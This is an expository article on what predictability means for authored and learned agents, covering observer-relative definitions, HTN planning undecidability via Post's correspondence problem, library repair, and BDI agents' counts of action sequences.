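# Readable specifications and predictable behavior in agent design

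## What "predictable" can mean for an agent

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its situation and acts on it. Thermostats, autopilots, programs that play Go and chatbots with access to someone's computer are all agents. The two main ways to build an agent are to write its decision procedure by hand, as rules or plans that anyone can inspect, and to have a computer fit the procedure to data, which usually produces a long list of numbers that nobody can read. Designers often assume that hand-written agents are predictable and fitted ones are not.

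Both halves of that assumption turn up in practical advice. Spring's *Building Effective Agents*, a guide for Java programmers, repeats advice from the AI company Anthropic that workflows, in which predefined code fixes the order of the steps, often give "better predictability and consistency" on well-defined tasks than agents that direct their own steps. The language model inside a workflow is still a learned system, so the programmer has fixed the order of the steps but not their content. The other half comes up in debates on autonomous weapons. According to Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, critics have called weapons with machine learning "unpredictable by design" because they in effect write their own rules. The article concedes that every autonomous weapon raises some worry about predictability, since its behavior varies with the surroundings in which it attacks.

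Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, had already argued against the idea that written instructions leave no room for surprise. He was responding to Ada Lovelace's 1843 remark that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". One version of her objection holds that a machine can never take anyone by surprise. Turing replied that machines surprised him "with great frequency", because he did too little calculation to know what to expect, or did it in a hurry, assuming for instance that the voltage in one place equaled the voltage in another. He thought the objection rested on the false belief that a person who learns a fact immediately grasps all its consequences, when someone still has to work them out.

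Turing thought a machine could surprise a user who knows its rules. He also expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" and still able, to some extent, to predict the pupil's behavior.

### States, actions and policies

For a robot that fetches boxes in a warehouse, the *state* is everything about the situation that is relevant to its next move, such as its position, its battery charge and the shelf it has to reach. Its possible *actions* are to move forward, turn, lift and recharge. A *policy* specifies which action the robot takes in each state. In an *authored agent*, people write the decision procedure, with rules such as "below 20 percent charge, go to the charger". In a *learned agent*, a training program adjusts the procedure, often the weights of a neural network, until the agent's behavior scores well on data or in trial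 runs.

Authored and learned agents are less distinct than the names suggest. Authors rarely write an action for every state. In hierarchical planning, for example, they write methods for breaking a task into smaller tasks, and the program may combine these into plans that nobody foresaw. Learned agents also have an authored part. Turing asked how a machine's rules of operation could change through learning, and answered that the rule governing the learning stays fixed while the rules it changes have "only an ephemeral validity".

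### Four properties and their tests

The terms in this area are loosely defined. *Mystery Machines* (2020), which announced a study of military AI by UNIDIR, the United Nations disarmament research institute, describes "significant ambiguity" over what it means for an intelligent system to be predictable or understandable. *Through a Glass, Darkly* describes international talks on military AI in which the word "transparency" covers explainability, understandability, predictability and reliability. It helps to consider four properties separately and ask how each could be checked.

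A *readable specification* describes how an agent decides, in a form that a person can inspect and follow. You can test for this by giving someone the description and a state, and asking them to work out the action with pencil and paper. The result has to include how long this takes, because otherwise every procedure would pass, even a neural network. If a network has ten million weights and each multiplication takes ten seconds, a single decision takes more than three years of nonstop work. A thermostat's rule takes a moment. Most written rulebooks fall somewhere between, and one with several thousand rules may take an afternoon per decision, even if each rule is plain.

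*Action predictability* is how well an observer can forecast the agent's next action or sequence of actions. The natural measure is the share of next actions the observer forecasts correctly, compared with a baseline. If the warehouse robot drives forward four times out of five, an observer who always predicts "forward" scores 80 percent without understanding the robot. Accuracy also depends on how far ahead the observer forecasts. An observer who is right about each step 90 percent of the time, with independent errors, gets a whole ten-step sequence right only about 35 percent of the time.

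*Outcome predictability* is how well an observer can forecast the result of an agent's actions, whatever steps it takes. Often only the result matters to the observer, as when a passenger in a self-driving car wants to know whether it will arrive, whatever the route. This kind of predictability is separate from success. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, write that the problem of predictability concerns both correct and incorrect results, and depends on whether people can foresee them when they deploy the system. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022), a glossary drawn from a survey of experts, also distinguishes predictability from reliability because a system can fail predictably.

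The check is to compare forecast success rates with observed ones. About 70 percent of the journeys that the observer gave a 70 percent chance should succeed. That alone is a weak demand. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six imaginary self-driving systems whose average performance is 62.5 percent. The first car's performance depends on how winding the road is, the second's on fog, and the next two cars' on both. The last two show no pattern that a simple formula captures. An observer who forecasts 62.5 percent before every journey is right on average about all six cars, but the forecast doesn't show which journeys are more likely to go well. The Brier score is a stricter measure. It is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), averaged over many trials, and lower scores are better. If every journey simply succeeds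 or fails, the flat forecast scores 0.23. An observer with a road map can score much better for the first car.

*Bounded competence* is a known limit on what the agent can do or will ever do. A designer establishes one by showing, by proof or from the way the agent is built, that a specified set of behaviors never occurs. A chess program that picks only from a list of legal moves will never move a rook diagonally, even if its choice among the legal moves is baffling. Testing gives a weaker result, since a million runs without a collision suggest only that the collision rate is below about three in a million under conditions like those of the tests. The "validity envelope" in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, the set of conditions in which a forecaster expects a system to work, is also weaker than a bound. It tolerates a stated amount of error, so it belongs with outcome predictability.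 Readable rules are one source of bounds, but engineers have also proved limits for a collision-avoidance network that nobody can read.

### Predictable to whom

To call an agent predictable, with no observer named, is to leave the claim unfinished. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* builds the observer into the definition. Fix a family of predictors that share a budget, which may limit their computing power, their memory, their time or their data. Let p̂ be the forecast that one of them makes, v the result, and S a scoring rule such as the Brier score. The unpredictability of the system is then

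Q = min E[S(p̂, v)],

the lowest average penalty that any predictor in the family can reach. With one road feature to work from, a simple predictor gets a low Q for the first of the six cars. The third and fourth need two features, and for the last two cars even both features give it little to go on.

Predictability depends heavily on the observer's budget. If the family contains every computable function and the system involves no chance, Q is zero. Any deterministic program, written or learned, is therefore perfectly predictable to an observer without limits, but that doesn't help a person who has four seconds. Chance sets a floor on the error. For a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time, even the best forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.21. A system that always fails also has a Q of zero, because predicting "failure" is always correct. This is why the paper recommends that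 designers weigh predictability against performance and not maximize it alone.

How well an observer can predict a program depends as much on the observer's information as on computing power. Turing put a small program on the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to a number not yet tried. Someone who had the text of the program could, with patience, have worked out any reply.

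The observer may also be a machine. A copy of a deterministic agent, run on the same inputs, predicts the original's next action without error, whether the agent is a neural network or a rulebook. Safety engineers can use this method, but it requires having the inputs in advance, and running the copy doesn't help a person predict what the agent will do in the next state. A claim that an agent is predictable therefore has to specify who or what the observer is, what information the observer has, and how much time the observer has to make the prediction.

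### Repeatability

An agent is repeatable if it behaves the same way each time it starts from the same conditions. Repeatability differs from predictability, though people easily confuse the two. A seeded random-number generator shows the difference. It repeatedly applies a short formula, beginning with a number called the seed. If the formula is "multiply by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after division by 16", the seed 7 produces a sequence that begins 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14. Suppose a toy robot turns left when the number is below 8 and right otherwise. Every time it restarts from 7, it turns left, left, right, right, right, left, right, right, right.

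How well an observer can predict the turns depends on what the observer knows. Someone with the formula and the seed can work out every turn with simple arithmetic. Someone with only the formula has to watch five turns to narrow the sixteen possible runs to one. To someone with neither, the early turns look like coin tosses. Practical generators use much larger numbers, so the pattern does not repeat in any run that a person would watch.

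The toy robot has a readable specification, and its outcomes are easy to forecast in one respect, because any sixteen consecutive turns include exactly eight to the left. Neither property follows from the robot being repeatable. A robot that tossed a real coin would not repeat its turns on demand, but anyone could still predict that about half of them would be to the left. Repeatability also requires the same starting conditions each time, which a programmer can arrange in a simulator but almost never in a corridor full of people.

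### Legible, predictable and explicable plans

These distinctions also came up in robotics, in research on how machines should move around people. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, separated two inferences that a watcher makes. A motion is *predictable* if a watcher who knows the goal can infer the movement, and *legible* if a watcher who has seen the movement so far can infer the goal. For example, a robot arm might reach for the left of two cups that stand side by side. The direct path is predictable, but at first it looks just like a reach for the right cup. Swinging wide to the left reveals the goal earlier, but few watchers would have predicted that path. Dragan and colleagues modeled both inferences by assuming that watchers expect efficient movement, and their experiments supported the model's prediction that the two qualities can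 conflict.

*Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2019) sorted the planning literature that followed and added another term to these two. A plan is *explicable* to the degree that it matches what the observer expects, given the goal. In the paper's example, a robot crosses a grid of cells and cannot go backwards. If two routes to the goal tie for shortest, an observer who expects a shortest route will find both explicable, but cannot tell which one the robot is taking until its second step. If the robot instead takes a longer route because its protruding arm might hit a wall, the observer does not expect this route, but can predict the rest of it after the first step because only one way to finish remains.

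All of these judgments depend on the observer's model of the robot, which for Chakraborti and colleagues includes the robot's goals and abilities and the observer's own capacity to compute. They found surprisingly little work on that capacity, and almost all the related studies assumed a perfectly rational observer. The assumption does little harm when a robot is crossing a room, because most people can see the shortest path. In a task with many possible combinations of steps, however, it ignores the limit on the observer's computation that led to Turing's surprises.

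Two years later, several of the same researchers combined the three notions in one model of the observer's beliefs. In *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues describe a manager who watches an office robot and considers several hypotheses about it, such as that it is delivering coffee or mail. The manager gives each hypothesis a probability and revises it with every step the robot takes. One more hypothesis, "none of the above", is that the robot moves at random. Explicability is the total probability of the named hypotheses, legibility is the probability of the true goal, and predictability is the probability the manager assigns to what the robot does next.

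The extra hypothesis changes which routes count as legible in some cases. Under the older definitions, a bizarre route that could only end at the coffee room is highly legible because it rules out the mail as the robot's goal. Under the newer model, the same route may lead the manager to think the robot is doing something else entirely.

Predictability in this literature is a form of action predictability. Legibility bears on outcomes, since an observer who knows the robot's goal has a fair idea of the intended end state. Explicability measures how well behavior fits expectations, which an observer can judge even after the fact. None of the three requires that anyone can read the robot's decision procedure or limits what the robot might do, so none corresponds to the first or last property in this table.

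| Property | Definition | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Readable specification | A description of how the agent decides that a person can inspect and follow | Can a person work out the action by hand, and at what cost? |
| Action predictability | How well a stated observer can say in advance what the agent will do next, or in what sequence | What share of next actions does the observer forecast correctly? |
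| Outcome predictability | How well a stated observer can say in advance whether the agent will succeed, or what end state it will reach | Do the observer's forecast success rates match the observed ones? |
| Bounded competence | A known limit on what the agent can do or will ever do | Which behaviors never occur, by proof or by construction? |

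## A method library that yields plans its authors did not foresee

Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning builds an agent from written procedures. People write down how each job breaks into smaller jobs, and a program called a planner assembles a plan from those pieces. Such planners date back to the 1970s and are still used in research. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha, 2026) uses one to direct simulated rescue boats. Anyone can read the procedures, but even the people who wrote them can be surprised by the resulting plans. For some libraries of procedures, no program can determine in advance whether the planner will produce any plan.

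### From tasks to actions

An HTN library consists of *operators* and *methods*. An operator describes a single action through its preconditions, the facts that must hold before the agent can act, and its effects, the facts that the action makes true or false. A method describes one way to carry out a larger task. It has preconditions and a list of subtasks, whose order the library's author may fix completely, partly or not at all. A task is *primitive* if an operator can carry it out directly and *compound* if it needs a method. A compound task may have several methods. The rescue boat, for example, has two methods for exploring an island's coast. It goes around the whole perimeter if it has explored none of the coast, and surveys the remaining stretch if it has explored some.

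Nau, Au and colleagues (2003), in *SHOP2*, describe a planner of that name that won one of the top awards at a planning competition in 2002. They liken methods to the "standard operating procedures" that people normally follow in a line of work, and report that most practitioners find them closer to how users think than a bare list of actions. In simplified form, the planner keeps track of the current state and the tasks still to do, and repeats these steps:

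1. Pick a task that no other remaining task has to precede.
2. If the task is primitive, find an operator whose preconditions hold, add the action to the plan and update the state.
3. If the task is compound, choose a method whose preconditions hold and put its subtasks in the task's place.
4. If nothing fits, go back to an earlier choice and try another option.

The plan is complete when no tasks remain.

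In one of SHOP2's examples, the planner has two packages to transport and two trucks. It uses a different truck for each package, although no method specifies this. The planner picks truck 1 for the first package, and the method for dispatching a truck includes a bookkeeping action that marks the truck as taken, so only truck 2 is free for the second. A reader who skips the bookkeeping action because it moves nothing and looks like a detail will predict the wrong plan.

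When several methods, trucks or orderings fit, SHOP2 tries them one after another. The author can set which one it tries first, so a second run on the same problem should give the same plan. But if the user asks for the lowest-cost plan within a time limit, SHOP2 returns the best plan it has found when time runs out, so a faster computer may return a better one.

A library's authors can also be wrong about the plans it will produce. At the 2000 competition, the team behind SHOP, the predecessor of SHOP2, wrote its libraries entirely by hand and made mistakes in two of them. SHOP produced incorrect plans, and the judges disqualified it from both domains. A proof about the planner, such as the one SHOP2 has, would not have prevented this, because it guarantees correct plans only if the library is correct.

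### Two jobs and one door

The SHOP team's libraries contained errors, but a library can surprise its author even when every line is correct. For example, an agent might schedule the work in an office with one locked room. Its only method for cleaning is to unlock the door, mop, and lock the door. Its only method for delivery is to enter, put the item down, and leave. Each method fixes the order of its own steps, but nothing fixes the order between the two jobs, so the planner may interleave them. Entering and leaving require the door to be unlocked, while the other four actions have no preconditions.

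A plan that does both jobs has six steps. Three of them belong to the cleaning, and there are 20 ways to choose which three. Most of these fail. The door starts locked, so "unlock" must come before "enter". The courier has to get out again, so "lock" must come after "leave". The whole delivery therefore falls between "unlock" and "lock", and the only freedom left is where the mopping goes. Four plans work:

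- unlock, mop, enter, put down, leave, lock
- unlock, enter, mop, put down, leave, lock
- unlock, enter, put down, mop, leave, lock
- unlock, enter, put down, leave, mop, lock

The two schedules that most people would try first, "clean, then deliver" and "deliver, then clean", both leave the courier at a locked door. An author who tested each method alone would find that cleaning works and delivery never does, and might conclude that the library cannot deliver anything. *Complexity Results for HTN Planning* (Erol, Hendler and Nau, 1994) states more generally that the effect of a compound task depends on both the methods the planner chooses and how the task's steps interleave with those of other tasks.

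Suppose an observer has the library, knows that the agent has both jobs to do, and treats the four plans as equally likely. By always guessing the likeliest next action, the observer gets 21 of the 24 actions in the four plans right. The first step is certain, and at the second step "enter" is right in three of the four plans. The observer can also predict the outcome with certainty, because every plan delivers the parcel and ends with the door locked. An observer who assumes that the agent finishes one job before starting the other will get the sequence wrong every time.

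The observer's job grows much faster than the library. With two deliveries by two couriers there are 1,680 interleavings, of which 140 work. With three there are 369,600, of which 16,800 work. The library is the same length in both cases. An agent that also recovers from failed steps during execution can go through even more sequences. Every working plan still starts with "unlock" and ends with "lock".

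SHOP2 lets an author limit the interleaving with the keyword "immediate", which makes a step directly follow the one before it. With a single delivery, marking "lock" leaves only the plan in which the courier comes and goes before the mopping, while marking "mop" leaves only the plan in which the mopping comes first. If the author marks both, perhaps because cleaning should be one uninterrupted job, these harmless-looking one-word edits leave no plan at all.

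### The set of plans as a language

Listing every plan becomes impractical after a few tasks, so it helps to describe the set as a whole. *Language Classification of Hierarchical Planning Problems* (Höller, Behnke and colleagues, 2014) treats each action as a letter and each executable plan as a word. The set of all plans is then a formal language, which is a set of strings, and the office library's language has four words. Linguists and computer scientists rank formal languages by how much memory it takes to recognize their words. *Regular* languages need only a fixed amount of memory. *Context-free* languages need memory for nesting, such as matching opening and closing brackets. *Context-sensitive* languages need more, but the amount stays in proportion to the length of the word.

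The ranking shows what methods add to a plain list of actions. In classical planning, the author writes only operators and a goal, and the planner searches for any sequence of actions that reaches the goal. *Assessing the Expressivity of Planning Formalisms through the Comparison to Formal Languages* (2016), by the same group, proves that no classical planning problem, in its basic form, can have "do *a* exactly three times" as its only plan. If the agent can do *a* twice in a row, the second time changes nothing, because the first has already made all its effects true. So if doing *a* three times reaches the goal, doing it once does too.

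Suppose a task called "trade" has two methods, "earn, trade, spend" and "earn, spend". The planner can use the longer method any number of times before ending with the shorter one. Every plan then consists of some number of earnings followed by the same number of spendings, although neither method contains a rule requiring equal numbers. *PSPACE Planning With Expressivity Beyond STRIPS* (Lauer, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar financial example to show what classical planning cannot express.

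Höller and colleagues found that libraries whose tasks all come in a fixed order yield exactly the context-free languages. When tasks may overlap, the plans can form languages that are not context-free, though they are always context-sensitive. Plans can go beyond the context-free languages because the planner can break down several tasks before fixing how their steps interleave.

Some questions that an observer might ask about an agent are now questions about its language. A sequence of actions could have come from the library if it is a word in the language. To work out what the agent could be trying to do from its first few actions, an observer can search for words that begin with those actions, as Höller and colleagues describe. The agent can do its tasks if the language contains at least one word, and whether it does is the hardest of the three questions to answer.

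### Why no program can always tell whether a plan exists

Erol and colleagues proved that no program can decide, for every library and set of tasks, whether a plan exists. Their proof starts from context-free grammars, which generate strings by replacing placeholder symbols with letters and further placeholders. Methods replace compound tasks with actions and further tasks in the same way, so an author can copy any such grammar into a library. Computer scientists already knew that no program can decide, for every pair of these grammars, whether both generate some common string.

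To turn this into a planning problem, Erol and colleagues gave the planner two tasks that may overlap, a writer and a copier. Each follows one of the two grammars and has its own action for every letter. The writer can produce a letter only while a fact called *turn* is true, and its action makes *turn* false and leaves a mark for that letter. The copier can produce a letter only if the matching mark is present, and its action removes the mark and makes *turn* true again. The two tasks therefore have to alternate, with the copier repeating each letter the writer has just produced. A closing action requires *turn* to be true, so the plan cannot end with a letter uncopied. The planner can finish only if both grammars can generate the same string, so a program that could always determine whether a plan exists could also determine whether any two such grammars share a string, which no program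 can do.

Like *turn*, the state of the office door is a fact that both jobs depend on, so the steps of one job determine which steps of the other are possible.

The proof uses only simple methods, each with at most two subtasks in a fixed order, and the only overlap is between the writer and the copier. The number of possible states is also finite, which Erol and colleagues thought might make the result surprising. In classical planning, a finite number of states lets a program determine whether a plan exists, because a plan never has to pass through the same state twice and the program can check every route that doesn't. But a compound task may require the agent to return to the same state many times, and the list of unfinished tasks can grow without limit. A systematic search will eventually find a plan if one exists but may run forever if none does, and there is no general way to tell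 whether a search that is still running will succeed.

Fixing the order of all tasks removes the problem. If each task finishes before the next begins, a program needs to know only which states each task can start from and which it can end in. It can store these in a table and check whether one task can follow another. In the office example, cleaning can start with the door locked and always ends with it locked, while delivery can start only with the door unlocked. Neither order works, so the program reports that no plan exists. *Tight Bounds for HTN Planning* (Alford, Bercher and Aha, 2015) showed that the hardest problems of this kind take exponential time even when the library has no variables, so a decidable problem can still take too long to solve in practice.

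An author can also forbid recursion, so that no task contains itself, directly or through its subtasks. Each task then expands to a limited depth, as when a factory builds components and combines them into a product. The office library has no recursion, which made it possible to list all its plans.

Lauer and colleagues recommend a third remedy, which is to drop every ordering constraint. A program can then decide with a modest amount of memory whether a plan exists, as in classical planning, but the library's author must write extra preconditions. If the office methods imposed no order, the six actions could come in 720 sequences, of which 120 would be possible given the door. In half of those 120, the courier would leave before entering, unless the author added a precondition that only someone inside can leave.

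| Kind of library | Sets of plans it can describe | Can a program always tell whether a plan exists? |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks may overlap and may contain themselves | Some that are beyond context-free, all within context-sensitive | No, as Erol and colleagues proved |
| All tasks in a fixed order | Exactly the context-free languages | Yes, but Alford and colleagues showed that it can take exponential time |
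| No task contains itself | Finite sets only | Yes |
| No ordering at all | Includes some context-free and some context-sensitive languages | Yes, with about as much memory as classical planning, as Lauer and colleagues proved |

### Three dominoes

A puzzle that fits on an index card leads to the same result as the grammars in the proof, which may seem contrived. In 1946 the logician Emil Post asked about dominoes that have one string of symbols on the top half and another on the bottom half. Given unlimited copies of each domino, can you lay some of them in a row so that the top halves and the bottom halves spell the same string? Computer scientists call this the Post correspondence problem, and Post proved that no program solves every case of it.

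Zhao (2002), in *Solving and Creating Difficult Instances of Post's Correspondence Problem*, begins with three dominoes. Domino 1 has 100 over 1, domino 2 has 0 over 100, and domino 3 has 1 over 00. Only domino 1 can start the row, since the others have different first symbols at the top and the bottom. Laying them in the order 1, 3, 1, 1, 3, 2, 2 solves the puzzle:

| Domino added | Top row | Bottom row | Lead of the top row |
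|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1001 | 100 | 1 |
| 1 | 1001100 | 1001 | 3 |
| 1 | 1001100100 | 10011 | 5 |
| 3 | 10011001001 | 1001100 | 4 |
| 2 | 100110010010 | 1001100100 | 2 |
| 2 | 1001100100100 | 1001100100100 | 0 |

The two rows match after seven dominoes, although after four the top row is five symbols ahead and there is no sign that the bottom row will catch up.

Seven dominoes is a short solution. Zhao wrote a program to find small sets whose shortest solution is as long as possible, and it found 199 sets that need more than 100 dominoes. Other sets have no solution, which can be easy or hard to show. If every domino has a longer string on top than on the bottom, the top row is always longer, so no solution exists. Many sets have no such simple pattern. SMT-LIB (2025), a collection of test problems for automated reasoning programs, includes sets of three dominoes, with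 no string longer than four symbols, that earlier researchers had found hard to settle. Later work solved most of them by other techniques.

An author can turn Zhao's dominoes into a method library. The writer spells out the top row and the copier spells out the bottom row. Each has two methods per domino, one that adds the domino and continues and one that adds it and stops. For example, the method that adds domino 1 to the top row and continues is "1, 0, 0, write more, tag 1". The tags come out in reverse order after the symbols, and the copier has to repeat them too, so both rows must use the same dominoes in the same order. The whole library has twelve methods and eleven actions. The solution above gives a plan of 41 actions, because its 13 symbols and 7 tags are each written once and copied once, and there is one closing action.

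Anyone can read those twelve methods in a minute or two, but finding out whether they yield a plan requires solving the puzzle. A program can always decide whether a set of two dominoes has a solution. Zhao gave seven as the smallest number of dominoes for which anyone had proved this impossible. *Computational Complexity of Model-Checking Quantum Pushdown Systems* (2025) cites a 2015 proof that lowers the number to five. With five dominoes the library has twenty methods, so no program can decide, for every library of twenty methods built this way, whether the agent will ever finish its task.

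Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is a similar result about computer programs in general. If some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property concerns the results a program computes, such as "never outputs a negative number", then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as its length, or to what the program does in its first thousand steps, which a checker can run. People can also still prove things about a particular program, or write programs in a restricted style that makes such proofs easy.

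Rice's theorem does not apply directly to basic HTN libraries, because they are not general-purpose programs. A program can always determine whether such a library allows a given finished sequence of actions. Preconditions in SHOP2's libraries, however, can call outside programs, and the theorem applies fully to those programs.

### Repairing a library from wanted and unwanted plans

Authors who cannot foresee every plan can still list some that the library should allow (a white list) and some that it should not (a black list). Lin and Bercher (2023), in *Was Fixing This Really That Hard?*, asked how hard it is to repair a library from such lists. A repair is a series of small edits to the methods, each of which adds or deletes either an action or an ordering constraint between two actions.

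Lin and Bercher showed that repairing the library is NP-complete when only a white list is given. A program can check a proposed repair quickly if it also has the steps by which the repaired library produces each plan, but no known algorithm finds a repair quickly in every case. They traced the difficulty to three things the lists leave out: which methods lead to each plan, which step of the broken-down task matches which action in the plan, and which method a missing action belongs in.

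The problem stays this hard even if the only edit allowed is to delete ordering constraints, a result that Lin and Bercher call strongly counterintuitive. Deleting all the constraints doesn't remove the difficulty, because someone would still have to check whether the library now allows the wanted plans. Deciding whether a library with no ordering could have produced a given sequence of actions is already NP-hard. A person with a readable library and a complete record of what the agent did may therefore struggle to say whether the agent kept to the library.

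A black list probably makes the problem harder, because showing that the library excludes an unwanted plan requires ruling out every way of deriving it, while a single derivation is enough to show that the library allows a wanted plan. Lin and Bercher place the combined problem between NP and the next level up in the standard ranking of computational difficulty.

A repair can go wrong even when it satisfies both lists, as the office example shows. Suppose the manager likes the plan "unlock, mop, enter, put down, leave, lock" and objects to "unlock, enter, mop, put down, leave, lock", in which the cleaner mops while the courier is inside. The plans differ only in the order of "mop" and "enter", which belong to different methods, so no ordering constraint inside a method can separate them. Deleting "mop" from the cleaning method and adding it to the start of the delivery method does separate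 them, and the library then allows the wanted plan and excludes the unwanted one. But these edits also make mopping part of every delivery, reduce cleaning to unlocking and locking the door, and allow a plan that nobody listed, "mop, unlock, enter, put down, leave, lock".

Lin, Höller and Bercher (2024), in *Modeling Assistance for Hierarchical Planning*, built what they describe as the first practical repair tool for such libraries. It handles only libraries whose steps have a fixed order and whose only fault is missing actions, and the author must supply one plan that ought to work. The tool turns the repair into another HTN planning problem. Each action in the supplied plan gets a copy that can occur only at its own position, so the planner can produce only that plan. Extra tasks in the gaps of each method stand for possible insertions, and the solution with the fewest insertions gives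 the smallest set of actions to add.

*Automated Repair of Totally-Ordered Hierarchical Task Network Domains via Context-Free Grammars* (Lutalo and Bercher, 2026) used a language model for the same task. Lutalo and Bercher removed the parts of the library that could not contribute to the plan, replaced all names with numbers and codes so that the model could not rely on their meaning, and asked it for the missing actions. A conventional parser then checked that the repaired library yielded the plan. They tested this on 156 faulty libraries, made by deleting each action from the methods with a probability of 30 percent. OpenAI's o4-mini repaired 145 of them within the 20-minute limit, compared with 57 for the 2024 tool and 76 for a faster version of that tool that does not guarantee a minimal repair. Where the smallest possible repair was known, the model found one of that size in 42 of 57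 cases.

An unreadable model is safe to use here because the parser rejects bad suggestions, but the parser checks only one plan. Lutalo and Bercher do not require the repaired library to match the original, and they leave the use of several wanted and unwanted plans to future work. Each method may serve many tasks, so an action added for one plan also appears in every other plan that uses the method.

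### What the library rules out

The written library still guarantees a limit on the agent's plans, including those nobody foresaw. In classical planning, any sequence of actions that reaches the goal counts as a plan. In HTN planning, a sequence counts only if the planner can derive it by breaking down the given tasks with the methods. Erol and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to get to New York and has no driver's license. A classical planner might have it learn to drive, pass the test and drive there. An author who does not want this can write the method for driving so that it applies only if the agent already has a license.

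Part of this bound is easy to check. A designer can start from the tasks the agent may receive and list every action in every method the planner could reach from them. An action that is not on the list will never appear in a plan. If no method in the office library includes "force the door", the agent will never plan to do so, however it interleaves its tasks. The check is fast even for a large library, and it works even where no algorithm can always decide whether a plan exists.

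Finer limits on the plans can be as hard to establish as the original question is to answer. Suppose the domino library's closing action is "sound the alarm". The alarm is on the list of possible actions, but whether any plan includes it depends on whether the dominoes have a solution. Authors who need such guarantees have a reason to fix the order of all tasks, because a program can then settle many more questions about the whole set of plans, such as whether any of them locks the courier in.

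The guarantee weakens under *task insertion*, where the planner breaks down the tasks as before but may also add any actions that help, whether or not a method mentions them. This is convenient for an author, who can write an outline and let the planner fill the gaps. In the office, the planner could now clean first and deliver afterwards by adding a second "unlock" before the courier enters, which would leave the door unlocked at the end. Under the original rules, every plan that did both jobs left the door locked. No method made that a goal, but a manager could easily have come to rely on it.

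Höller and colleagues show that a method can still require the agent to do something at least twice, but can no longer limit how many more times the agent does it. Only the preconditions and effects of the actions can set that limit. The method that requires a license for driving no longer keeps the agent from learning to drive if a driving test is among the available actions.

Task insertion loosens the limit on what the agent may do, but it also makes it possible to decide in every case whether a plan exists. The planner never has to follow a recursive method further than the shortest way to end the recursion, because it can insert whatever actions are still missing.

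The designers of the rescue boats could make a similar tradeoff. A boat that finds no plan for its goal, and no other goal to adopt, stays idle until the situation changes. Rizzo and colleagues suggest that they could add ChatHTN, a planner that asks ChatGPT how to break down a task when the library has no suitable method. The boat would then get stuck less often, but people could no longer learn everything it might plan to do by reading the written methods.

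## Plan-based agents with countless action sequences and steady success rates

An HTN planner works out a complete plan before the agent acts. When conditions change quickly, that plan may be out of date before the agent finishes it, so many designers build agents that decide as they go. The best-known design is the *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) agent, whose name comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of how people act on plans. The agent's beliefs are the facts in its memory about its situation, its desires are its goals, and its intentions are the plans it has begun to carry out. People write the plans, and most are short enough to read in a minute. When an agent has a few dozen plans, nobody can foresee its full sequence of actions, but it can be easy to predict that it will reach its goal.

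### Getting home by train, bicycle or bus

Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, explain the design with an agent that has to get home. It has three plans:

| Plan | When it applies | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| A | A train is imminent | Walk to the station, check that the train is on time, catch it, walk home |
| B | It is not raining and the agent has a bicycle | Cycle home |
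| C | Always | Walk to the bus stop, check that buses are running, catch one, walk home |

The process starts with an event, in this case the arrival of the goal "go home". The agent collects the plans written for that event, keeps the ones whose conditions hold, picks one and carries out its steps in order. If a step fails, the plan fails. The agent then checks the conditions again and picks a plan it hasn't tried. The goal fails only when no untried plan applies. A step can also be a smaller goal, which the agent handles through the same process.

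Suppose a train is due soon. The agent walks to the station and finds that the trains are delayed, so Plan A fails at its second step. It is raining too hard to cycle, so the agent walks to the bus stop. There it finds that the drivers are on strike, but the rain has stopped, so it cycles home. None of the three plans describes this sequence of actions.

A planner discards dead ends before acting, but a BDI agent may have already walked to the station when its plan fails, so its failed attempts are part of its action sequence. This is why three short plans allow so many sequences. Plans A and C can each fail at any of four steps, and Plan B at one. If the weather and the timetable can change so that any untried plan may apply, there are 3 ways to get home at the first attempt, 18 at the second and 48 at the third. Adding the 96 ways to try all three plans and fail gives 165 sequences from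 the nine steps in the plans.

In larger agents, goals have subgoals. Bordini, Hübner and colleagues (2020), in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*, observe that a plan library is usually just a collection of plans, and that the relation between some of them remains "in the mind of the designer". To show how the plans fit together, researchers draw a *goal-plan tree*. Below each goal are the alternative plans for it, and below each plan are its subgoals. For each goal it pursues, the agent has to complete one plan, including all of that plan's subgoals.

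### Counting the sequences

Winikoff and Cranefield calculated how many action sequences such a tree allows. They began with a uniform tree that has *d* layers of goals. Every goal has *j* applicable plans, and every plan has *k* subgoals, except the plans at the bottom, which contain only actions.

Suppose at first that nothing ever fails. The agent can achieve a bottom goal in *j* ways, one for each plan. A plan one level up has to achieve *k* of these goals in turn, so there are *j* × *j* × ... = *j*^*k* ways to complete it. The goal above has *j* such plans to choose from, which makes *j*^(*k*+1) ways. The next layer gives *j*^(*k*²+*k*+1), and in general, for *k* greater than 1, the number of successful paths is

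N = j^((k^d − 1)/(k − 1)).

The exponent is the number of goals the agent pursues in a single run. With two plans per goal, two subgoals per plan and three layers, the agent pursues one goal at the top, two in the middle and four at the bottom. It chooses between two plans seven times, so there are 2^7 = 128 successful paths.

Now suppose that actions can fail, and that when one plan fails the agent tries the other. Each of the goal's two plans can succeed in *s* ways and fail in *f* ways. The goal can succeed in 2*s* ways with the first plan tried and in 2*fs* ways with the second, for a total of 2*s*(1 + *f*). It fails only if both plans fail, in either order, which can happen in 2*f*² ways.

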